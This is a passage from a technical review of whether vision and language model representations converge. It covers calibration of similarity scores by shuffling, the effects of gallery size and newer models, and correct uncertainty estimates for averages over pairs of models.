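5. Pool the K shuffled results with T and sort them from lowest to highest. The value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, is the threshold τ. With α = 0.05 and K = 500, this is the 476th of 501 values.
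6. Rescale the observed score:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A perfect score of 1 stays 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. For example, a mutual kNN score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.149, and a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of the 501 values that are at least as high as T. Since T is one of them, the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002.

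All layers need the same random order because this preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers. If each layer had its own order, the scores would vary more independently, and their maximum would tend to be too high. Shuffling should also come before taking the maximum, because some of the inflation remained when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then picked the highest corrected score.

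Shuffling adds little computation because each new order only rearranges the rows and columns of tables that the researcher has already computed. On an older consumer graphics card, 200 shuffles take 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual kNN. In tests on unrelated random data, the procedure gave false positives at most about 5 per cent of the time, which is the limit set by α = 0.05.

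### The retest

Gröger and colleagues then reused the 204 vision-language pairs and the Wikipedia captions from the 2024 study. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's rank in ability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Pairs | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
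| Debiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The correlations for neighbourhood measures hardly changed, while those for measures of overall geometry fell by about half or more. Replacing the ranks with the 2024 study's continuous measure of ability gave similar results. In a comparison of language models with video models on 1,024 videos, calibrated CKA again showed no trend, but mutual kNN rose with language ability for the two larger video models.

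A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86, but with 12 language models it is too imprecise to distinguish a moderate trend from no trend. It also measures how consistently the score rises with ability, not how much it rises.

All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, most of them with the lowest possible p-value, so the calibrated scores don't suggest that the models have unrelated global geometries. For CKA, calibration weakened the evidence for convergence, but the evidence for agreement remained.

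### The Aristotelian hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*. Two models that arranged everything at the same distances would also have the same neighbours, so the Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the other way round.

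They add that models agree on which contexts are close but not on how close they are. Their evidence comes from CKA with a Gaussian kernel, which counts two contexts as similar only if the distance between them is not much larger than a chosen bandwidth. At the smallest bandwidth, 0.1, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores were about zero and most pairs did not differ significantly from chance. At bandwidths of 2 and 5, agreement was statistically significant but no longer rose with the models' ability.

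The result at the smallest bandwidth seems to be weak evidence that the models disagree about distances. The raw score stays near 1 after shuffling, which suggests that almost every context resembled only itself. If so, both tables contain little besides their diagonals, which leaves hardly anything to compare between the models.

Gröger and colleagues suggest that different training methods stretch distances differently but preserve the order of neighbours. Shi and colleagues tested a version of this idea on 136 vision-language pairs. They predicted one model's squared distances from the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never falls. If the models differed only in how they stretch distances, the curve should fit much better than the line. In the median pair, it explained only about a tenth of a per cent more of the discrepancy. The models therefore differ in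 more than scale, and their rankings of the distances between contexts differ considerably. It is also disputed whether ten neighbours out of 1,024 contexts are meaningfully local.

### Did calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself could have caused the loss of the CKA trend. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the highest chance score of any layer pair, and that pair may not be the one with the highest observed score.

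Calibration can reverse the order of two models, as an invented example shows. Two language models are each compared with the same vision model. The small one has a best score of 0.30, and the highest chance score among its layer pairs is 0.10. The large one has a best score of 0.36, but one of its other layers has a very high effective dimension, which raises its highest chance score to 0.25. If the thresholds equal these chance scores, calibration gives 0.22 for the small model and 0.15 for the large one. If the chance score at the best layer pair was 0.10 for both models, correcting at that pair would give 0.22 for the small model and 0.29 for the large one.

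Shi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by tracking CKA as model size increased within four families of language models. The correlations below are rank correlations with model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Raw highest CKA | Calibrated highest CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
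| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in the Pythia family, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. For three of the families, the researchers had forecast the thresholds from the features of single models before scoring any of the new models. When they used layers at a fixed depth instead of the maximum, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that "global convergence remains open".

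This reply is a convincing criticism of the method but provides only limited evidence for global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The mechanism in the example also can't be the whole explanation. The researchers expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88.

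The two studies also report different results for debiased CKA. In the retest, its correlation with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, whereas Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in each family. Shi and colleagues measured the trend against model size within each family, while Gröger and colleagues pooled all pairs and used ability, which may account for part of the difference. In theory, calibration should have little effect on this measure. With 1,024 contexts, debiased CKA for mismatched inputs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so the threshold should be low for every pair. It is therefore hard to explain the drop in the retest as the removal of chance similarity.

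In both studies, the mutual kNN trend survives calibration, but its direction can depend on the preprocessing. Using the 2024 study's preprocessing, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between model size and mutual kNN for BLOOMZ models at mid depth, after subtracting the chance score. When they scaled the vectors without cutting off extreme values, the correlation was −0.92. The correlation for CKA also reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00. Both versions had already been corrected for chance, so shuffling can't help choose between them.

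### What shuffling leaves open

A score above the threshold is evidence against the hypothesis that the two models are unrelated. That hypothesis is easy to reject when the models process matching images and captions. Two models that only separated maps from photographs of people would probably pass, since captions of maps differ from captions of portraits. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the models share a detailed representation of the world or only a few coarse distinctions.

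The test also assumes that every matching of contexts would be equally likely if the models were unrelated. Grouped contexts violate this assumption. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 sentences from 50 news articles. Sentences from one article share a topic and a style, and a full shuffle breaks up these groups in one model but not in the other. The models may then appear to agree on individual sentences when they only agree on which article a sentence comes from. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for such data. Shuffling sentences within each article keeps the agreement about articles in the baseline, so only finer agreement counts as similarity.

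Xiong and colleagues point out that shuffling also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of contexts. Every shuffle uses the same 1,024 images and captions, so the threshold doesn't measure how the score would change with a different set. To estimate that uncertainty, they recommend resampling the contexts and the coordinates together, unless the distance between the models is close to zero, which makes resampling unreliable.

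The list of models stays fixed in the same way, and the retest happens to show how much this can matter. Gröger and colleagues also computed the RV coefficient, an older statistic identical to linear CKA once the columns are centred. To save computing time, they did this only for the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2 vision models. The correlation with ability fell from 0.92 to 0.31 in these pairs, while for linear CKA it fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across all 204. The measure, captions and language models were the same, so the difference comes almost entirely from the choice of vision models.

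## From 1,024 examples to 15 million, and from older models to newer ones

Shuffling leaves the captioned images and the list of models fixed. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) changed both. They searched for each model's nearest neighbours among up to 15 million captioned images, and in the larger collection vision and language models shared hardly any of their ten nearest neighbours. They also tested newer language models, which departed from the older models' trend on four of six benchmarks.

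### More candidates for ten places

In the 2024 design, each example's ten neighbours come from the other 1,023 examples. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 examples as queries but enlarged the gallery, the set that supplies the neighbours. One gallery held a million captioned images from English Wikipedia, and another held 15 million from LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2-base with OpenLLaMA-3B, using the layers that agreed best on the original 1,024 examples.

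Duplicates would distort such a test, because two copies of one picture are close neighbours in any model. The researchers removed repeated captions and images with nearly identical digital fingerprints. The caption "coat of arms" alone had occurred 2,716 times. These removals cut the Wikipedia pool from 3.6 million examples to 2.4 million.

The mutual kNN score with k = 10 fell from 0.135 with 1,024 examples to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But when k grew in proportion to the gallery size n, at k = n/100, the score remained stable.

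Enlarging the gallery left the models and the queries' vectors unchanged but brought the nearest neighbours closer. With a million Wikipedia examples instead of 1,024, the average cosine similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in OpenLLaMA (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). In a small gallery, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make.

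A hypothetical case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a gallery is divided into 100 equal categories, and two models group the examples into the same categories but rank the members of each category independently. With 1,000 examples, each category has ten members, so the ten nearest neighbours are nearly the whole category and the score is close to 1. With a million examples, each category has 10,000 members, and the expected overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours gives a score of only 10/10,000, or 0.001. Setting k to n/100 makes the neighbourhood as large as the category again and brings the score back to nearly 1.

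A fixed k is therefore a finer test in a larger gallery. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 examples, but the closest 0.00007 per cent of the 15 million in the LAION gallery. Setting k = n/100 gives each query 150,000 neighbours in the LAION gallery.

The real score falls much less steeply than in the invented case. The gallery grew about 15,000-fold while the score fell 17-fold, so 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues put this ratio at about 800, which is the result of using the chance level for a million examples, and consider it irrelevant because identical representations would agree at every scale. Some of the remaining agreement is trivial. Most of the matches they display from the large galleries are near-duplicates that the filter missed, such as two crops of one photograph.

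The decline appears even within Wikipedia, before the last step to LAION changes the kind of material as well as the amount. It persisted when the researchers chose the best layers anew for each gallery size, and when they used larger models or language models from other families. New captions of nearly 500 words per image, written by Google's Gemini model, raised the scores but didn't stop the decline. Comparisons of a language model with a video model and an audio model showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 examples.

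### Two models of the same kind

To check whether the decline was specific to comparisons between vision and language, Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models that take the same kind of input. With k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. Mutual kNN scores for such pairs fell by at most half, while scores between vision and language models fell roughly fifty-fold.

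The control shows that dense galleries do not destroy all agreement. It is a less convincing benchmark for how well models from unrelated developers should agree, because both pairs come from a single family. DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less than the two DINOv2 models, though their score was also fairly stable. Shi and colleagues compared five vision models with different training methods and found that their overlap at k = 1 levelled off at 0.08 to 0.09 from about 2,000 images onwards. They used middle layers rather than the best ones, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, the range of 0.35 to 0.62 may depend heavily on the pairs chosen.

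Huh and colleagues could not say whether a score of 0.16 on the original 1,024 examples was high or low. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* provides further scores on those examples for comparison. The best pair of layers in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B scored 0.143, while two vision models reached 0.538. Three systems trained to match images with text scored 0.199 (CLIP), 0.079 (SigLIP 2) and 0.224 (a Qwen model). By this comparison, 0.16 is far below the agreement between two vision models but normal for a vision model and a language model, even when they have been trained together.

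### Coarse agreement or a harder test

Gröger and colleagues concluded that agreement on local neighbourhoods survives correction for chance. Koepke and colleagues object that these neighbourhoods are only loosely local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 correspond to k = n/100. Agreement survives at that setting in any gallery, which they take as a sign of shared broad categories, but it collapses on finer neighbourhoods.

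They apply the same argument to convergence. Among 1,024 examples, stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10. Among a million, the differences between language models narrowed and the trend disappeared, but it came back at k = n/100. Part of the narrowing is arithmetic, since differences shrink when all the scores shrink. Still, the trend's return at k = n/100 suggests that the agreement that grows with ability is mostly about broad neighbourhoods.

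Shi and colleagues reply that the two studies applied different tests. They describe what happens to the neighbours of a single example. Draw a boundary that encloses its k nearest neighbours in model A. Model B places some of these too far away and brings outsiders in. If κ is the expected number that model B pushes out, at the boundary where as many are expected to enter as to leave, then for independently drawn examples

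$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{replaced neighbours}]-\kappa\,\big|\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

With k = 10 and κ = 2, for example, the models should differ on between one and three of the ten neighbours. Adding examples brings the ten nearest neighbours closer, so the boundary of the neighbourhood moves inwards. The two models disagree about any given distance as much as before, but the same disagreement can now move more neighbours across the boundary. The score falls even though the relation between the models has not changed.

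They measured the effect with galleries of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from COCO. The table gives the slope of the score on a logarithmic scale for k = 10.

| Pairs compared | Median slope | Change when the gallery doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different random starts (4 pairs) | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models (10 pairs) | −0.21 | −14% |
| Vision and language (15 pairs) | −0.57 | −33% |
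| Chance | −1.00 | −50% |

The scores hardly changed when the ratio of k to gallery size was constant, with medians for k = 100 within 4 per cent of those for k = 10. Scores from galleries of different sizes are therefore comparable at the same ratio, although those for k = 1 deviated by up to 19 per cent. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* also found stable scores at a constant ratio, using galleries of about 100 to 1,000 images from another set.

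The reply is correct about the measurement, and Koepke and colleagues describe a fixed k in much the same way. Scores of 0.135 in a small gallery and 0.008 in a large one don't contradict each other. But the reply does little to support the claim that models are heading towards one representation, because models that shared one would pass the harder test too. Two copies of a language model with different random starts do pass it. The difference in slopes, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that the pairs with the steepest slopes also started with the lowest scores, so the slopes aren't separate evidence. They also tried to predict the decline from measurements at 1,024 images, and for vision and language their method gave a slope of −0.24 instead of −0.57.

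Coarseness also does not fully explain the earlier calibration results. Koepke and colleagues suggest that the same coarse overlap is reflected in both the neighbourhood agreement, which remained after calibration, and the global agreement, which did not. If so, we would expect both to rise with ability, or neither.

A single k measures agreement at only one scale. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) proposes an index that reaches 1 only if two models agree on the neighbours at every k from 1 to N − 2. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* also tries to go beyond ten neighbours, by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the examples. It finds that agreement rises with model size and concludes that convergence extends to global structure. But a minimum spanning tree always includes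 the link from each example to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the measure is largely mutual kNN with k = 1.

### Order within a category

Researchers in this debate have so far inferred coarse agreement from neighbourhood size. Koepke and colleagues also tested it directly on ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into 1,000 classes such as breeds of dog. They used Gemini to describe each photograph, then computed RSA separately within each class. This measures whether two models agree on which pictures of one breed, or which descriptions of them, are most alike.

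Six language models, including models from different families, agreed with each other at 0.94 to 0.98 within classes. Language models therefore share a consistent fine order, and the collapse in large galleries does not show that fine structure is mere noise. These figures come from only 15 pairs, at layers that the researchers chose for high agreement, and one author wrote all the texts. On the Wikipedia images, language models reached an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99 over all examples with Gemini's descriptions of any length, but one pair from different families dropped to 0.75 with the original captions. The style and quality of the texts clearly affect agreement, so 0.94 to 0.98 should not be taken as the general level between language models.

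Vision and language models agreed less. The table shows their agreement as a share of what pairs of vision models reached.

| Measure on ImageNet | Vision–language agreement relative to vision–vision |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all images | 51–58% |
| RSA within classes | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | about 84% |

Longer descriptions helped up to roughly 100 to 250 words and then made little difference, so missing detail in the captions is probably not the main cause of the gap.

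Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. The table supports this only in part, because relative agreement was about as high within classes as between class averages. Their better evidence comes from rebuilding each model's vectors from its strongest directions of variation. The RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. The remaining directions contain structure that is consistent within each model but absent from the other. The fall was smaller for class averages, and for two vision models it was only 0.02.

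### One caption, many images

The Wikipedia test pairs every image with exactly one caption. Outside such datasets, many captions fit one image and many images fit one caption. To test how this affects the score, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and another with 11 generated captions for each photograph, adding the extra images or captions one at a time.

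Mutual kNN with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as the researchers added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. In the first case, once a prompt has 12 images, the other 11 can fill all ten places in each image's list of neighbours. The language model has only one vector for the prompt, and the researchers count identical vectors once, so its ten neighbours must be other prompts. The two lists then share almost nothing, however well the models agree about the prompts.

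On the same vectors, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Both were also nearly constant, at lower levels, as captions were added. A version of mutual kNN that fixes the neighbourhood radius and treats siblings as one item was stable too. The many-to-many result therefore shows that standard mutual kNN falls when the numbers of images and captions are unequal, as it does when models disagree, so the result isn't evidence that vision and language models differ. The study's revised text presents it as a limitation of the method. The score also fell on data that wasn't generated, both for Wikipedia captions that belong to five different images and for images with five different captions.

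### Fifty-five language models

For the second change, the researchers went back to the original 1,024 examples and k = 10 but used more language models. They started with 19 from the 2024 study, including those from its additional comparison with newer families, and added 36 more recent ones, such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. The vision models were four sizes of DINOv2.

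For each benchmark of language ability, they fitted a straight line to the 19 older models that predicts agreement with DINOv2 from the benchmark score. They then applied this line, without refitting it, to the newer models and computed

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

where $a_i$ is a newer model's actual agreement, $\hat a_i$ the line's prediction and $\bar a$ the newer models' average. A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average for every model gives 0, and a line that does worse than this gives a negative number. For a line fitted to the same models that it predicts, R² can't be negative, but here the line comes from other models.

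R² can be negative even when agreement still rises with ability. Suppose three new models, in order of ability, score 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, and the old line predicts 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20. The squared errors sum to 0.0029, while the squared distances from the average of 0.15 sum to 0.0018. R² is then 1 − 0.0029/0.0018, or −0.61, because the line is too high and not steep enough.

| Benchmark | 19 older models (fit) | 36 newer models | Newer, base only | Newer, post-trained |
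|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 | −1.11 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 | −0.48 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 | −3.61 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 | −4.55 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 | −12.54 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 | −11.01 |

All values are averages over the four DINOv2 models. On the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the line fitted to the older models predicts the newer models worse than their average does, with R² from −1.75 to −0.58. It still has some predictive value on HellaSwag and Wikitext. These two are closer to the text prediction that language models are trained on, but many recent models score near the top of such benchmarks and are hard to tell apart.

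The lines also differed in how well they fit the older models. On GSM8K, the line explained only a third of the variation, and Huh and colleagues had described the relation as a sudden rise, so the failure of a straight line there is unsurprising. The failure on ARC is more informative, because the original fit was nearly as good as for HellaSwag.

Plots of the individual models also suggest that agreement has levelled off. Newer models that outperform Llama-3-70B, the strongest older model, do not agree more with DINOv2. With calibrated RSA and CKA in place of mutual kNN, R² was negative on all six benchmarks, and curves fitted without assuming a straight line flattened among the more capable models. For CKA, the trend was weak even among the older models, where the line explained at most 32 per cent of the variation.

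### Base models and a fixed vision model

Many of the newer models have been post-trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Post-training could move their representations away from those of vision models and hide a trend that continues in base models, which are trained only to predict text. Koepke and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 25 recent base models and 20 recent post-trained ones. The trend did not hold in either group, so post-training can't be the whole explanation.

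The same check weakens the partial success on HellaSwag and Wikitext, where R² is positive for the 36 mixed models but negative for base models and post-trained models separately. The two separate groups together contain 45 models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with those for the 36. But if the line mainly captures a difference between the two types of model, it will fit a mixture well and each type badly. Whether the old trend "partly holds" therefore depends on which new models are included. The study gives no intervals showing how much these R² values could vary with the choice of models.

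A more basic limit is that only the language models improved. The Platonic hypothesis is about vision and language models both becoming more capable. If DINOv2 fails to represent something about an image, a better language model can't match it there, and the score will level off even if the hypothesis is true. The plateau appears with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they are one family with one training method. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the joint growth of vision and language models to future work. They also softened their wording on the trend. The abstract they first released in April 2026 said that it does not hold for newer models, and the revised abstract says that it saturates.

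*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* changed the vision model and the captions at the same time. It measured how closely 21 language models, old and new, agreed with DINOv3 and correlated that agreement with their MMLU scores.

| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia, the original 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
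| DOCCI, long and human-written | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

On the DOCCI captions, the correlation with ARC was 0.73, but there was no significant relation with GSM8K. The trend held when the captions were shortened, so the study attributes it to the captions being clean and visually informative, not to their length.

These correlations are compatible with the negative R² values, because a correlation across old and new models can be high when the old, weak models score low, even if agreement is flat among the new ones. The extrapolation test is better suited to detecting a plateau, and the correlations are better evidence that the choice of captions affects the trend. However, the p-values assume that the 21 language models are independent observations, and the models come from only six families.

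## Why 703 pairs of 38 models are not 703 observations

The p-values for 21 language models in the previous section were calculated with each model as a separate observation. Comparing models with each other adds a further difficulty, because pairs that share a model are not independent. The precision of an average over pairs therefore depends mainly on the number of models and much less on the number of pairs.

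*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) deals with this problem for 38 language models. Tieman and Markou compare the models' outputs and errors, not their internal states, but their treatment of pairs applies to any score computed from two models, including RSA, CKA and mutual kNN.

### Thirty-eight models and their shared mistakes

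Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because the second model is little help if it gets the same things wrong in the same way.

They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 texts in total, and measured how different the models' texts were with a compression program. Such a program shortens a text by exploiting its patterns, so if two texts have patterns in common, it can compress them better together than separately. With C for compressed length and xy for the two texts joined end to end, the normalised compression distance is

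$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}$$

If two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 650 bytes together, the distance is (650 − 400)/500 = 0.5. It is close to 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for texts that share no patterns.

Part of this distance reflects only which characters the texts contain. Tieman and Markou removed that part by shuffling the bytes of every response 20 times, recomputing the distances, and subtracting what the shuffled distances predicted. The remainder measures differences in how the models order their text.

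The models also answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times per question. For each pair, the researchers calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer in cases where at least one was wrong. They corrected this rate for chance, using the two models' error rates and the tendency of the other 36 models to choose the same wrong answers.

Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes. With the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their responses held constant, the rank correlation averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks (95 per cent interval −0.309 to −0.122) and was negative on every one. This result depends on the shuffling step, since the unadjusted compression distance had a slightly positive correlation with shared mistakes (0.101, with only accuracy held constant).

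The interval from −0.309 to −0.122 describes variation between benchmarks. Tieman and Markou calculated it from the ten benchmark correlations, as one would for any ten measurements. But all ten correlations use the same 38 models and the same text distances. A different set of models could move them all in the same direction, and the interval doesn't allow for that. They also calculated an interval for each benchmark by resampling models, and only four of the ten excluded zero. If the 703 pairs were independent, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.04, and a value of −0.216 would be more than five standard errors from zero.

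Tieman and Markou limit their conclusion to the models they evaluated, which suits the first kind of interval. For a claim about other models, one would resample the models many times, recompute all ten correlations on each resample, and average the ten.

They also estimated how much of the variation between pairs comes from individual models. A statistical model given only which two models are in each pair could account for 58.6 per cent of the variance in the ranks of the compression distances. For shared mistakes, the figure was between 61 and 85 per cent, depending on the benchmark.

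### The variance of an average over pairs

Suppose the score of models i and j is

$$x_{ij}=\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average score in the population of models. The model effect $a_i$ is the amount by which model i raises or lowers its score with every partner, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is specific to the pair, including measurement noise. For example, a language model trained mostly on computer code might have lower scores with all the other models, and so a negative effect. We assume all these effects are independent, with variance σ_a² for the model effects and σ_e² for the pair effects.

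Each model belongs to M − 1 of the M(M − 1)/2 pairs. In the average over all pairs, the effect of each model therefore has the weight

$$\frac{M-1}{M(M-1)/2}=\frac{2}{M}$$

and the average is

$$\bar{x}=\mu+\frac{2}{M}\sum_i a_i+\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}e_{ij}$$

Because the effects are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by its squared weight. The M model effects contribute M × (2/M)² × σ_a², or 4σ_a²/M. The pair effects behave like ordinary independent observations and contribute σ_e² divided by the number of pairs:

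$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})=\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{M(M-1)/2}$$

The second term soon becomes small because the number of pairs grows with the square of M. The first term shrinks only as 1/M, so halving the standard error takes about four times as many models.

The conclusion holds even if effects don't add up. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) gives a version of the formula for face recognition, where testers compare photographs of each person with photographs of everyone else. It needs only two quantities, the variance of a single pair's score and the covariance of two pairs that share a member. *Network Data* (2019) explains that pairs without a common member are independent under the usual model of such data. With 16 models, each pair shares a member with only 28 of the other 119, but these overlaps contribute nearly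 all of the variance when model effects are substantial.

Applying the formula to Tieman and Markou's figures shows how little information the 703 pairs contain. If model effects make up 58.6 per cent of the variance of a score, the average over all 703 pairs is about as precise as an average over 32 independent pairs. If they make up 85 per cent, the equivalent is 22 pairs. These equivalents apply to a simple average, but Tieman and Markou's main result is a correlation, which may lose more or less precision. The share of variance from model effects will also be different for representation scores, and researchers have to estimate it for each measure.

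### A worked example

Take a roster of 16 models and set both variances to 0.01, which means that model effects and pair effects each have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of the average is then

$$\frac{4\times0.01}{16}+\frac{0.01}{120}=0.0025+0.00008=0.00258$$

and the standard error is its square root, about 0.051. A researcher who treats the 120 pairs as independent would calculate the standard deviation of the 120 scores, about 0.166, and divide it by √120 to get 0.015. If the average score is 0.50, the correct 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, while the researcher would report 0.47 to 0.53.

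More precise measurement of each pair would not help much. Even if σ_e were zero, the standard error would be 0.050.

| Models | Pairs | Standard error | Standard error if pairs were independent | Standard error with σ_a halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.051 | 0.015 | 0.027 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 38 | 703 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
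| 100 | 4,950 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

The fourth column becomes more misleading as the number of models grows. With five models, the incorrect standard error is half the correct one, and with 100 models it is about an eighth.

The study would need about 100 models to reach a standard error of 0.02. If σ_a were half as large, about 25 would be enough (27 with the pair term included). Researchers can reduce σ_a by studying only models that are more alike, but then the conclusion applies only to that kind of model.

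Another way to reduce the problem is to compare two scores on the same set of models. If a model is unusual on both measures, much of its effect cancels in the difference. Tieman and Markou compared compression distance and distance in meaning this way, as predictors of shared mistakes. They resampled the models and calculated the difference between the two correlations in each resample, because checking whether two separate intervals overlap would ignore the variation the correlations share.

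### When model effects look like links between models

Model effects can also mislead a researcher looking for pairs with a special similarity. In another study of outputs, *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and repeated each question eight times. Most models gave the same answers, and 95 per cent of the trees named were "oak". Parikh then tested all 5,460 pairs for an unusual number of shared rare answers.

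The first test compared each pair with random partners and flagged 259 pairs. However, two models that often give answers other than the most popular one will share rare answers even if they have no other connection. A second test accounted for this and flagged 515 pairs, more than the first because it used a different baseline. When Parikh also accounted for how far down the list of popular answers each model's answers tend to be, no pair stood out.

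Two tendencies of individual models could therefore account for all 259 pairs in the first test. As Parikh points out, one pair shares too few rare answers for the final test to have much power, so the test may have missed real connections.

### Resampling whole models

In practice nobody knows σ_a and σ_e, and many statistics are more complicated than an average. A model-level bootstrap estimates the uncertainty from the scores themselves. Tieman and Markou used the following procedure with 2,000 repetitions.

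1. Draw M models from the roster at random, with replacement, so that some models appear several times and others not at all.
2. Form all pairs of the M draws and look up their scores. If a model appears twice, it brings all its pairs twice.
3. Leave out pairs that consist of a model and its own copy.
4. Recompute the whole statistic, including any ranking and any adjustment for other variables.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95 per cent interval.

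Step 3 is necessary because a model's similarity to itself is perfect and would raise the average. With 38 models, a typical resample contains about 24 different ones. The procedure reuses the existing scores, so it takes little compute even when the scores took days to calculate. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) proves that resampling units in this way is valid for large samples, for averages and many nonlinear statistics.

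Two similar-looking procedures give intervals that are too narrow. The first resamples single pairs, which treats them as independent. The second draws models but keeps every pair of each drawn model, including its pairs with models that were not drawn. Every resample then still includes every model, so the results vary too little. Fogliato and colleagues prove that this second method, common in face recognition, underestimates the variance. Their formula implies that it captures only about a quarter of the variance due to model effects, which makes the standard error about half as large as it should be. In one simulated example, it could lead a tester to conclude that one of two equally accurate face recognition systems was better.

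The correct procedure errs slightly in the other direction, making the interval too wide. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) studied tables with two kinds of unit, such as customers and films, and found that resampling both kinds counts the pair-specific variance about three times. The same holds for pairs of models. In the worked example this hardly matters, because the pair effects make up only 3 per cent of the variance. If there were no model effects, the interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as it should be.

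Owen's setting also matches comparisons between vision and language models. To resample the 204 pairs of the 2024 study, one draws 12 language models and, separately, 17 vision models, and keeps the scores where they meet. The variance of the average is

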